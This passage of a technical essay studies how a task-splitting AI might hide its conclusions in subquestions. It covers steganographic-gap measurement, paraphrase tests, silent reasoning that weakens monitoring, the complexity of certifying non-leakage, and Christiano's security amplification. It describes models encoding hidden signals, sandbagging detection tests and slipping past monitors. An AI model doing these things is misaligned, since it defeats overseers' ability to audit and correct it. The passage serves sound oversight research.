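A reader from outside the system can't be expected to decode a private code between decomposer and solver. Anwar and colleagues base a measurement on this limitation by giving the same message to two models. The *receiver* is the intended recipient, and the *sentinel* is a trusted model of similar ability that has no access to the code.

Their measure builds on usable information, the improvement in a limited reader's predictions, but lets the tester choose how to score them. Accuracy is often more practical than surprise in bits, because probabilities are hard to compare between language models. Let U(Y|X) be the best average score a model can achieve on target Y from the question X, and U(Y|X,Z) its best score when it also has the message Z. Then

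I = U(Y|X,Z) − U(Y|X)

is what the model gains from the message. The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap,

Δ / I_receiver = 1 − I_sentinel / I_receiver,

which is 1 if only the receiver can use the message and 0 if both gain equally. If a message confuses a model, Anwar and colleagues use its score without the message, so neither gain can be negative.

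They tested the measure on their coin-flip models. Alongside the one that wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, they trained one that could also use "East" for heads and "West" for tails, and one that used no code. Each coded model was the receiver of its own reasoning:

| Receiver | Sentinel | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four codewords | No code | 0.92 |
| Two codewords | No code | 0.70 |
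| Four codewords | Two codewords | 0.29 |
| Any of the three | The same model | Near 0 |

In the third row, having the reasoning raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 points and the sentinel's by 37, so the gap is 1 − 37/52 = 0.29. The sentinel faced two unfamiliar codewords in both the second and third rows, yet the gaps are very different. A model that already reads "Sun" as heads can probably guess what "East" means. The tester therefore has to measure what a sentinel can extract rather than infer it from how much of the code the sentinel knows.

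The method has three conditions:

- **The tester can intercept the message and replay it to both models.** This is easy when subquestions are text.
- **The tester can observe the response safely.** A solver that only answers questions meets this condition, but one that sends emails or changes files would need a simulated environment.
- **The message has its effect during the test.** If a solver stores a hint in a shared file and uses it a week later, the test finds nothing.

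Anwar and colleagues prove that even when these conditions hold, the gap can be zero despite the presence of a code if the test leaves out something the receiver needs to decode it. For example, a decomposer might write "When did" to mean yes on even dates and no on odd dates. If the test covers both kinds of date but omits the date from the solver's prompt, the solver learns nothing from the wording. In normal use, the solver would have the date and could decode the answer. The tester should therefore give the solver everything it would ordinarily have.

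They also prove that any finite list of targets misses some possible hidden message. That is less of a problem for decompositions, because the tester already knows which secret to look for.

A gap can also appear without any code if the sentinel is worse at using ordinary text. Comparing several sentinels helps rule this out, since a gap that remains with very capable ones is harder to attribute to a lack of ability.

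### When every model can read the answer

A large gap suggests a private code, but a text can hide an answer without one. Anwar and colleagues also measured the gap for the loan summaries that conveyed a verdict through their tone. Given a summary, the trained receiver and the untrained sentinel both predicted the decision correctly about 88 per cent of the time. The receiver gained 11 points from the summary and the sentinel about twice that, so the normalised gap was −1. By their definition, the summaries contained no steganography, because any capable model could pick up the tone.

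That verdict would be dangerously reassuring to an overseer of decompositions. If a subquestion calls Paramore "the older of the two bands", the solver and the sentinel can both read the phrase. Each might become 30 points better at guessing the decomposer's conclusion, and the gap between them would still be zero. The main figure for the overseer is therefore the total the solver extracts, compared with a control decomposition. The gap helps the overseer choose a remedy. An open hint needs a stricter rule about what subquestions may contain, whereas a private code might disappear if the overseer replaced the solver with an unrelated model.

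The results of the loan experiment also depended on what the tester asked for. When the target was the applicant's nationality instead of the decision, neither model extracted anything from the summaries, even though nationality determined the tone. The tester should therefore ask a reader to guess the decomposer's conclusion, not the fact or memory that led to it.

A solver asked to guess the answer could recognise the test and deliberately do badly. Anwar and colleagues point out that ignoring the message would look suspicious. To avoid notice, the solver would have to do about as badly as the sentinel, and a tester can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

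### Rewording the text and training on both versions

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has used a different test to find out whether reinforcement learning taught a model to hide reasoning in its text. Anwar and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Collect reasoning that led the trained model to correct answers.
2. Have another model reword it, keeping the content but changing the expression.
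3. Take two copies of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Train one on the original reasoning and the other on the reworded version.
4. Compare them on new problems. If the copy trained on reworded text does worse, the original wording may have carried something useful.

The test depends on its second step, rewording, so Anwar and colleagues tested that step by itself. They taught a model six ways to encode an applicant's nationality in a loan summary, and to decide the loan from that summary. Before rewording, the model made the intended decision every time with all six codes. They then tried a mild rewording prompt, adapted from the one in the original test, and a more aggressive one that told the model to disrupt any hidden signal.

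| How the summary encodes nationality | Accuracy after mild rewording | Accuracy after aggressive rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Same facts interpreted favourably or unfavourably | 100% | 100% |

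Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the mild version fully removed only one code. The aggressive version did better against the codes in format and wording, but it damaged the content of 16 per cent of the summaries. In one, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. Neither version had much effect on the last two codes, because they lie in the meaning, which a faithful rewording keeps.

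Either result of the full test is therefore ambiguous. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no code, the code may have survived rewording, or the copies may have failed to learn a code that the original model could use. If the copy trained on reworded text does worse, it may have lost a code or merely some correct facts. The test's developers had acknowledged such problems. Anwar and colleagues add that they planted their six codes deliberately, and that codes which arise during training may be easier to destroy.

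Someone testing a decomposition could skip the retraining and give the same solver both the original and the reworded subquestions. The ambiguity would remain, and it is worse for decompositions because many hidden answers are part of what the subquestions mean. If the hint about Paramore is still there after the rewording, the solver will give the same answer to both versions, and the comparison won't reveal the hint.

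The steganographic gap detected all six codes, with the receiver 27 to 52 percentage points more accurate than the sentinel. However, one of the largest gaps overstated how much the code hid from the sentinel. The summaries with capitalised or lower-case headings were longer than those the sentinel had learned from, and it was right only 48 per cent of the time. Its accuracy reached 65 per cent when it first rewrote each summary in its own style.

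Rewording can also help expose a code. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to reword the coin-flip reasoning so that the sentinel could use it, with a penalty if the receiver's answer changed. This made the hidden content readable to the sentinel and nearly closed the gap. The method would leave the answer in a subquestion, so the overseer should use it to inspect subquestions, not to clean them before sending them to a solver.

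### How strong the reader should be

Telling the reader to answer at once should stop it from working out the answer itself. Anwar and colleagues gave their models the same instruction and limited replies to ten tokens (short pieces of text). This restriction was effective as long as models had to write out their steps to solve anything difficult.

Preventing models from writing out their reasoning no longer restricts the strongest ones much. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had anticipated. One change is that models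 increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

Estimates for a wider range of tasks are similar. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the best models before Astra could do tasks that take a person about three minutes, without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the tasks Astra gets right half the time this way probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that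 models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. The trend will probably continue, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture both improve silent reasoning.

A strong reader can make the test miss a leak or report one that isn't there. If it can silently answer the original question, it will score close to 100 per cent with any split, so even a subquestion that states the answer can't raise its score much. A slightly weaker reader may be able to answer only when the question is split well. It will then score higher with a skilful split that leaks nothing than with a clumsy control, and the tester may take the higher score as evidence of a leak.

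A much weaker reader avoids both problems but misses more, as T5-Base did with explanations. Another option is to hide the bands' names from the reader, as is done with a blind decomposer. The reader can still detect that a subquestion describes band B as the older of the two. But hiding details can also hide a leak, since a reader that couldn't see the number 641 would miss the leak in the question about it.

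A strong reader isn't a problem when the conclusion is planted. If a coin toss decides which conclusion to plant, knowing when the bands formed doesn't help the reader guess it, however fast the reader can think. The tester can therefore drop the ban on working, use the strongest reader available and let it reason without a time limit. Anwar and colleagues found that more reasoning makes a reader better at extracting the answer. When they forced sentinels to think longer about the coin-flip text, the gap shrank, and the sentinels more often worked out what "Sun" and "Moon" stood for.

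To detect a conclusion the decomposer reached itself, the tester still needs questions where the reader can't predict that conclusion from the question alone. These questions become harder to find as readers improve.

A reader's relation to the decomposer may matter as well as its general ability. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher. Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 recovered more of the hidden content than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because related models have similar tendencies or because newer models have stricter safeguards. A tester should include a model related to the decomposer among the readers, particularly if the solvers are also related to it.

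Silent reasoning also makes it harder to keep the decomposer from reaching a conclusion. A model that can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything down may have answered the question before it writes the first subquestion, even if an overseer told it to split the question without solving it and its written reasoning contains no answer.

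## What a clean test result proves

Suppose a tester plants opposite conclusions in a decomposer on hundreds of questions, and several readers study the subquestions without finding a leak. Although one clear leak would have proved that the decomposer leaks, finding none doesn't rule out leaks on other questions or leaks that another reader might have noticed.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studies this imbalance for a simpler kind of leak. In its setting, a model knows a fixed secret, such as an access code, and a program called the *judge* checks whether a single output discloses it. A tester can show that the model leaks by finding one prompt that makes it disclose the secret. Certifying that it doesn't leak requires an argument that covers every permitted prompt, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their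 length.

### Finding a leak and ruling one out

Feng and Stiller describe the difficulty using complexity classes, which group problems by how much computing they take. Their general results cover any model and judge that run reasonably fast on texts of limited length:

- Deciding whether *some* prompt leaks is NP-complete. In an NP problem, anyone can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes (here, a leaking prompt), and the NP-complete problems are the hardest of these.
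- Certifying that *no* prompt leaks is co-NP-complete if the model makes no random choices. In a co-NP problem, anyone can quickly check a proof that the answer is no.
- Certifying that no prompt leaks with a probability above an exact limit, such as 20 per cent, is complete for "co-NP with a PP oracle". PP problems ask whether more than half of a vast number of random choices lead to a given result. In this class, a "no" is quick to check for someone who gets the answers to PP problems for free.

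For the first two results, Feng and Stiller construct a model that reads its prompt as a list of true-or-false values and reveals the secret exactly when those values solve a logic puzzle. Finding a leaking prompt then means solving the puzzle, and certifying that the model never leaks means proving that the puzzle has no solution. A solution is short and easy to check, but every unsolvable puzzle has a short, easily checked proof that it is unsolvable only if NP equals co-NP, which most researchers doubt.

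When outputs are random, even a single prompt can be hard to judge. One leaking output proves that the prompt's probability of leaking is above zero, but not that it is above a limit of 20 per cent. Much of the difficulty comes from prompts whose probability is extremely close to the limit. If the tester can assume that a prompt leaks either more than 30 or less than 10 per cent of the time, 100 samples give the right verdict with a probability of at least 86 per cent, though the tester still has to find the worst prompt.

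These results make it very unlikely that any fast method can certify every model. They don't rule out a proof about one particular model.

### From one secret to two runs

Feng and Stiller's theorems don't apply directly to hidden answers, because their judge compares one output with a known secret. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, so a tester has to compare what the decomposer does under different conclusions. Older results about small programs suggest that the same difficulty applies to hidden answers.

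Yasuoka and Terauchi (2010), in *Quantitative Information Flow*, considered programs without loops or randomness whose variables are all true or false. Checking noninterference for these programs is co-NP-complete, as is certifying that no prompt leaks. In *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011), they showed that certifying a limit on the size of the leak is at least as hard as any problem in PP. Certifying that a leak is small is therefore harder than certifying that there is none, unless co-NP and PP turn out to be the same.

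*The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private* (Gaboardi, Nissim and Purser, 2019) considers programs that use randomness. It shows that verifying differential privacy, which limits how much a change in one person's data can alter the probability of any output, is as hard as Feng and Stiller's third problem. The proof uses a program with one secret bit and many possible outputs, where the problem is to decide whether any output is more than three times as likely under one value of the bit as under the other. If the bit is a yes-or-no conclusion and the outputs are decompositions, this is a test for a relaxed form of text-level noninterference. The theorem covers programs in general, so the claim that any particular language model is hard to certify is still an inference.

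The exact definition of a leak also matters. In *Beyond Verification* (2025), a decision about a person leaks if it rules out everyone who shares that person's public data but lacks a sensitive trait. Detecting such a leak is complete for a class that probably extends beyond both NP and co-NP.

Another limit of Feng and Stiller's guarantee is that it covers paraphrases and encodings of the secret only if the judge can recognise them. Since undetectable steganography is possible in theory, no judge or reader can be sure of recognising every hidden answer. A planted-conclusion test doesn't require anyone to recognise hidden answers.

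A second advantage of planting conclusions, compared with reading messages, is that the tester knows which conclusion lay behind each decomposition, provided the decomposer accepted it. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor can know exactly how often an agent sends each message and still not know how much private information the messages carry. Two agents can send the same messages equally often, while one reveals a private bit every time and the other reveals nothing about it. To tell them apart, the monitor would have to know which private data lay behind each message.

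### How much a random check misses

Feng and Stiller also measured how often a limited search misses a real leak. They took versions of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, that had been trained to memorize made-up 16-character secrets and to refuse various requests for them. They tested 48 pairs of a secret and a trained model. Each prompt combined one each of eight roles, eight requests, eight answer formats and eight circumstances, which gives 8⁴ = 4,096 prompts per secret. They ran all of them, so they knew exactly which ones leaked the secret.

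Thirty of the 48 pairs leaked on at least one prompt. A tester who checked only 256 prompts at random would be expected to see no leak in 41 per cent of those 30 pairs, mainly because many of the leaks were rare. Thirteen of the 30 pairs leaked on seven prompts or fewer.

| Leaking prompts among the 4,096 | Chance that 256 random checks miss them all | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
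|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 63.6% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27.4% | 569 |

Feng and Stiller also tried a search that favoured prompts resembling those that had already leaked. In 256 checks, it found about 28 per cent of a pair's leaking prompts on average, compared with 6 per cent for random checks. But it missed every leak in about 43 per cent of the pairs, because it had nothing to guide it until it found a first leak. A search that finds many leaks in some models can therefore find none in others that do leak.

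If 256 random checks find no leaks, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at most 46 of the 4,096 prompts leak. As with the sample sizes for planted conclusions, this puts an upper bound on how common leaks are but doesn't show that any particular prompt is safe. Nobody has measured whether hidden answers are as rare and scattered as these leaks. If a decomposer leaked its answers on only a few subjects, a random sample of questions could easily miss them.

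Even the complete check gave different results depending on whether the model processed prompts in batches or one at a time. Feng and Stiller first ran the prompts in batches of eight, then ran all of them again singly. The number of leaking prompts hardly changed, from 2,489 to 2,485, but of the 2,658 that leaked in at least one run, 342 leaked in only one. The verdict on one pair reversed because its only leaking prompt in the batched run didn't leak when run alone. When Feng and Stiller repeated the single-prompt run in the same order, every output was identical.

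A separate search with other prompts had already extracted the secret from the same pair. The clean result from the single-prompt run was correct for those 4,096 prompts, but the model could still reveal the secret. By analogy, someone testing a decomposer should report how they ran the models, including the batch size, and shouldn't expect the result to hold for other kinds of questions.

### What makes certification possible

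Feng and Stiller prove that a tester who can only submit prompts and look for leaks has to try every prompt before certifying a model. A tester can avoid this by using knowledge of the model's inner workings, or can limit the possible messages so that there are few enough to try them all.

Feng and Stiller give an example of the first approach. Language models use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. Suppose that every layer of a model except the last combines information only from nearby words, and the last takes a single weighted average over the whole text. An algorithm can then move through the positions one by one, keeping track of only the last few words, and find the worst possible prompt without checking every prompt. But with two layers that each combine information from the whole text, certification is co-NP-complete again. Current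 language models have many such layers, so this algorithm can't certify them.

Limiting the messages is more practical. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of output by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no output carries at most 1 bit, a choice from a list carries somewhat more, and free text has no fixed limit. The paper uses these types to restrict what an isolated model can send back to a planner, because that model may have read malicious text. Girrens and Wang restrict the reply in a similar way, but their planner still writes the question as free text. To prevent hidden answers, an overseer would have to restrict the question.

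*L3M* (2026), a system for running AI agents, includes a design that limits how much a question can reveal. A private agent can send a researcher agent with internet access a question of exactly k bytes, which can reveal at most 8k bits. This bound holds only if the designers close every covert channel between the two agents or include it in the count, and the system doesn't yet enforce such a limit. Even a 20-byte question could carry 160 bits, far more than the one bit it takes to give away a yes-or-no conclusion.

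Free text allows far more possible messages. *StateBridge* (2026) estimates that 64 tokens can carry about 1,101 bits. At that estimate, the number of possible 64-token messages has more than 300 digits, so nobody could try them all.

#### Counting the messages in three fields

Suppose the decomposer can't write text and instead fills in three fields for each subquestion about The Shins and Paramore:

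| Field | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Band | The Shins, Paramore | 2 |
| Event | Formation, first concert, first recording, first album | 4 |
| Form of the answer | Year, month and year, full date | 3 |

This gives 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 possible subquestions, or log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits. If the overseer's software always sends one subquestion about each band, in a fixed order, the decomposer has 12 choices for each band and 12 × 12 = 144 possible decompositions, which can carry up to about 7.2 bits. The small number of possible subquestions therefore doesn't rule out a leak. If the software also sets the form of the answer and requires the same event for both bands, only four decompositions remain, or 2 bits.

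The count is small enough for the tester to check every combination. With the solvers set to give their most probable answer, the tester runs all 24 subquestions, then gives each of the 144 possible pairs of answers to a fresh recomposer. If all 144 final answers are correct, no decomposer can make the final answer to this question wrong through these fields, whatever conclusion it has reached and however it disguises it. If some are wrong, perhaps because comparing one band's first concert with the other's first album is misleading, the overseer can forbid those combinations. The check takes 168 runs and works without planting a conclusion, but it needs known correct answers. The result covers only this question and holds only if later use has the same running conditions.

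Longer sequences are also manageable if each step has few options. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) considers an agent with ten permitted kinds of action and one option for anything forbidden. Eight steps give 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences, which Metere regards as few enough to check exhaustively.

Pandey and colleagues show that a restricted format can also reduce a leak that reading the messages would miss. In their test, one agent sends another a message naming which of 16 routes to use for an incident report. If software replaces each message with a standard form of the route it names, the receiver makes the same decisions as before, but the wording can no longer carry hidden information. The sender could then signal only through its choice of routes, including wrong ones, and this limited the leak to 0.028 bits. The limit holds even if the two agents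 share a secret key. It is so low because each report has one correct route. A decomposer usually has several reasonable subquestions to choose from, so standard wording alone would leave it more room to signal.

### How to word the claim

Most decompositions won't fit into a few fields, so an overseer will usually have test results instead of a complete check. A claim based on those results should state which questions it covers. For example, a specification in *Lumos* (2025), a system for certifying language models, covers questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsuitable for patients with another. It states how to draw these questions at random from a particular medical database, so anyone can tell whether a question belongs to the set.

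The claim should also name the readers. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates that combine formal proofs with judgements by models or people, and warns that every certificate depends on those judges. One certificate measures how much a result changes when a model rewords the input. If the model rewords badly, the measurement can be correct and still misleading. Similarly, a low score from a weak reader provides little evidence about what a solver could learn from the same subquestions.

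With invented figures, a careful claim about the two-band questions might read:

The test uses questions from a published list that ask which of two bands formed first, and includes only those for which the decomposer accepts either planted conclusion. Reversing that conclusion changes a solver's date on fewer than 0.1 per cent of these questions. Three named readers guess the planted conclusion at most 52 per cent of the time. These limits hold with 95 per cent confidence for the named model versions, run one prompt at a time at fixed settings.

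The claim doesn't cover conclusions that the decomposer reaches by itself. A decomposer could also state its conclusion outright on one question in 25 and stay within the limit on the readers' guesses, as long as it gave nothing away on the others.

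## Consequences for factored cognition and iterated amplification

Supporters of factored cognition and iterated amplification hope that a tree of small tasks will show how the system reached its answer, catch mistakes that a single model would make, and protect the system from inputs that could manipulate a single worker. Tests can only limit how often hidden answers occur, so an overseer needs to know how a hidden answer affects each benefit.

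The tree becomes a false record of how the solver reached the answer. If a loaded subquestion leads a solver to date The Shins to 2006, the tree shows a conclusion that follows from two dates, although the conclusion came first and the solver chose one of the dates to fit it.

Solvers can still catch errors when the decomposition gives the answer away, provided they check their own parts, as with the division by 641. If they defer to the decomposer, they correct none of its mistakes, and the overseer runs a whole tree only to get the decomposer's first guess.

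Whether isolating a solver protects it from manipulation depends on what the subquestions contain. If a user's document includes a long, misleading argument for skipping a safety check and the decomposer accepts it, the decomposer might ask a solver, "Since the safety check is unnecessary, what is the quickest way to finish?" The solver then receives the argument's conclusion as a premise. Because it is isolated, it can't read the argument itself, which is the only text that would have let it judge whether the premise was sound.

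### Security amplification

Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, thought small enough tasks could provide this protection. Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* distinguishes two ways a cooperative worker can fail. A worker might fail by chance, say on one day in a million, and a large group can tolerate this because few members will fail at once. But some inputs, such as a clever argument for sabotage, might make the worker fail every time. Christiano calls such an input an attack. Ten copies of a worker that read the same argument will all fail, so a vote among them doesn't help. *Security amplification* is the problem of building a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

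Christiano's solution is to prevent every worker from reading anything complicated enough to be an attack:

1. Imagine a process that produces random questions. Half the time, it picks a random question and outputs one of the subquestions that would come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that the process outputs Q, the complexity of Q is −log₂ µ(Q) bits.
2. The group splits a complex question into less complex ones, and continues until it reaches basic questions that it can't split further.
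3. If every basic question is less complex than the simplest attack, splitting turns even a complex attack into harmless pieces.

The second step requires each subquestion to be less complex than the question it came from, which Christiano shows is true if nobody can easily guess the original question from the subquestion. For example, a subquestion about when an event happened could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Many questions lead to it, so the random process produces it often and its complexity is low. If each question has N subquestions, no single original question may account for more than 1/(2N) of the total probability of the questions that could have led to the subquestion. With N = 16 that is 1/32, so the subquestion has to discard about log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information about the original.

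A subquestion can meet this condition and still reveal the decomposer's conclusion. For example, "In what year did Paramore, the older of the two bands, form?" could come from a comparison of Paramore with any of hundreds of bands, so a solver couldn't guess the original question. But it would know that the decomposer had concluded Paramore is the older band.

#### Meta-execution

Christiano's procedure for splitting tasks this finely is called *meta-execution*. It stores the input as a tree of short messages, which contain text and pointers to other messages. A worker sees only a few messages at a time. It can open the message a pointer leads to, ask a new copy of itself a question, or reply. It can ask a copy which of two items is larger without reading either, by passing on pointers to them. To interpret a sentence, some workers would each read a single word, while another handled "the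 sentence made of these words". A phrase that would make any worker misbehave could then pass through the system without any one worker reading all of it. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution couldn't achieve this by itself, but still found the basic approach plausible.

In estimating how much a worker can safely read, Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰. People could test roughly the lower number. One person generating a question every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, and ten people about 2 million. Christiano guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would by searching at random. A year of deliberate searching by ten people could therefore be equivalent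 to testing 100 million random questions.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders treats these figures as the number of possible inputs a worker may receive. The lower limit is then log₂ 10⁸, or about 27 bits, and the upper limit is about 100 bits. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 already give 10⁸ possible inputs.

A size limit can keep out elaborate manipulative arguments, which need space, but even the safe limit leaves ample room for a yes-or-no verdict. An allowed set of 100 million inputs could consist of 50 million neutral subquestions, each in two wordings, one for when the decomposer expects yes and one for when it expects no. The verdict would use 1 of the 27 bits, leaving 26 for the question. A search for attacks probably wouldn't flag either wording. A worker that reads the loaded one remains honest and helpful, so this isn't an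 attack in Christiano's sense, but the worker may give a different date.

### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders calls a worker with such a limit a *low-bandwidth overseer*, using the word "overseer" because the worker's answers also train the next model. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of the input as it can in that time. Ought's workers, who have 15 minutes each, are high-bandwidth, and so are current planners and executors that exchange free text.

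| | High-bandwidth | Low-bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| What a worker can read | Whatever fits into its time | One of a fixed set of short inputs |
| What it can draw on | Common sense and skills it can't put into words | Only skills that work on small pieces |
| Main weakness | One corrupted worker can pass an attack to others | People must first find explicit ways to split each task |
| Room for a hidden answer | No fixed limit | About 27 bits at Christiano's safe limit |

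Low bandwidth makes the group much less capable. No worker could read the whole of a French sentence, for example, so the group would translate it less well. If the task were split far enough, the workers might only be able to recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss if the group can learn to use outside sources safely, including human translators. Saunders points out that people who find iterated amplification plausible often picture the high-bandwidth version, while Christiano's hopes for security rest mostly on the low-bandwidth one.

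A small set of inputs makes testing easier. Saunders notes that one could record a worker's reply to every allowed input and replace the worker with the resulting table. A tester could use the same table to compare the replies to the two wordings of each subquestion. If both rows contain the same date, the choice of wording can't pass a verdict to this worker. A program could make this comparison across 100 million rows, provided the tester knows which rows are for questions about the same fact.

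### Harmless pieces that add up to a harmful result

Limiting what each worker reads may not protect the group. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. One winner, the commenter eric_langlois, argued that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that suitable workers passing small messages can run any computer program. An attacker who can't corrupt any worker might therefore still write an input that makes the whole system run a harmful computation.

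The comparison was with *return-oriented programming*, a way of attacking software without adding any code to it. The attacker chains together short, legitimate fragments of the program's own code into a sequence that does what the attacker wants. Saunders added that small messages could make matters worse, because workers who see so little may be unable to notice such an input. Christiano awarded $3,000 for the argument, as a reason to expect security amplification to be harder than it looks.

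One reply is that even if a system can run any program, an outsider may not be able to choose which one it runs. That depends on which states an attacker can bring about through the inputs the system accepts. Another reply, from Saunders, is to hope that malicious inputs would be hard to find or would rarely work. Neither reply rules out the attack.

Christiano had already accepted the wider point that a group of well-behaved workers can behave badly. For example, one worker might describe what a user wants, and another might find the action that best fits the description. Each task is reasonable, but together the workers optimise strongly for a description that may be mistaken. Christiano wrote that the people involved would need to understand which kinds of optimisation cause trouble to avoid this. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification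 proposal* (2018), arguing that good people who operate the parts of a machine can't make it act well if none of them understands what the whole machine is doing. Christiano agreed that this could happen and suggested settling the disagreement through experiments on simple tasks.

The list of candidate divisors that stopped before 641 was a small example of the same weakness. Limits on message size and tests of individual subquestions both miss such an omission, so a tester also has to compare final answers.

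### How small effects accumulate

Large trees have many decomposers, and each of them may influence the result a little. Suppose a tester has shown that reversing any one decomposer's conclusion changes the probability of a given final answer by at most e, whatever the others do. Let Pᵢ be the probability of that answer after the tester has reversed the first i of n conclusions. Then

|P₀ − Pₙ| ≤ |P₀ − P₁| + |P₁ − P₂| + … + |Pₙ₋₁ − Pₙ| ≤ n × e.

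With e = 1 per cent and n = 100, the limit is 100 per cent, which no system can exceed. Some trees reach it. Suppose the top recomposer picks one of 100 branches at random and repeats its answer, and each branch follows its own decomposer's conclusion. Reversing one conclusion then changes the answer 1 per cent of the time, but reversing all 100 changes it every time.

Limiting how much each decomposer's text can vary with the conclusion is only slightly more useful. If the statistical distance between its texts under opposite conclusions is at most 1 per cent for the same inputs, the bound on the distance between the final answers grows to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, after 100 decompositions.

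Ought's tree of 10,101 workers is already too large for a 1 per cent limit on each decomposition. The person at the top and the 100 first-level assistants all delegate, so there are 101 decompositions. Keeping the total below 1 per cent would require a limit of about 0.01 per cent for each one, which takes about 30,000 pairs of runs per decomposition without a change. A tester could instead plant opposite conclusions throughout the tree and run the whole tree 300 times each way. If no final answer changes, the total is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Both tests take about 6 million worker runs, but the second doesn't require the tester to assume that the limits hold for every combination of conclusions. However, it doesn't show where in the tree a leak occurred.

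Ordinary mistakes accumulate too. In an early experiment by EleutherAI, an AI research group, GPT-3 worked through nested arithmetic step by step. Its accuracy fell from 66 per cent at one level of nesting to 17 per cent at three, and a single wrong step often spoiled the answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, point out that a system with an error rate of 1 per cent per step should expect to fail after about 100 steps. They nevertheless completed a puzzle of over a million steps, partly by letting models vote on every step until one answer led by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

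1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 99 per cent and k = 3, the error rate falls to about one in a million.

Voting corrects random errors, but it strengthens the effect of an answer hidden in the subquestion. It needs independent samples and a correct answer that is more likely than any wrong one, and a shared hint can violate the second condition. Suppose the correct date is 1996, but a loaded subquestion lowers the chance that a solver gives it to 40 per cent, and the solver otherwise answers 2006. If the winning answer must lead by k votes, the correct date wins 23 per cent of the time with k = 3 and less than 2 per cent with k = 10. The overseer would then see a clear majority for the wrong date. Meyerson and colleagues took the division into steps as given, so no decomposer could load the question in their puzzle.

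### What distillation learns from copied answers

In iterated amplification, the tree's answers become training labels for the next model. Suppose the root model would be right on 80 per cent of questions by itself, and the tree on 90 per cent if its solvers worked independently. If 30 per cent of the tree's answers are really copies of the root's conclusion, the labels have an accuracy of

0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 24 + 63 = 87 per cent.

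If a share c of the answers are copies, the labels are 10 × (1 − c) points more accurate than the root. This gain shrinks linearly as c rises and is zero when every answer is a copy.

The loss compounds over several rounds. Assume that the next model learns its labels perfectly, and that independent solvers halve the root's error rate each time, as they do when accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent:

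| Answers copied from the root | Accuracy of the first labels | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99.4% |
| 30% | 87% | 97.7% |
| 60% | 84% | 93.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 84.5% |
| All | 80% | 80% |

These figures also assume that copying is equally common on easy and hard questions. It is probably more common on hard ones, where solvers know less and are more likely to follow a hint. Suppose the root is right only half the time on the 30 per cent of questions with copied answers, and independent solvers would have raised this to 75 per cent. The loss is then 0.3 × 25 = 7.5 points, and the labels are 82.5 per cent accurate. This removes three-quarters of the tree's benefit, although most of its answers are still independent.

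The overseer can't tell from the labels which answers are copies, and must therefore measure copying before distillation. Planted conclusions provide an estimate. If reversing the root's conclusion reverses the final answer on 30 per cent of a random sample of yes-or-no questions, roughly 30 per cent of the labels depend on that conclusion. High accuracy doesn't rule out copying, because a tree that copies a strong root's answers can produce better labels than a tree that works out its own answers under a weak root.

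#### Imitation or reinforcement?

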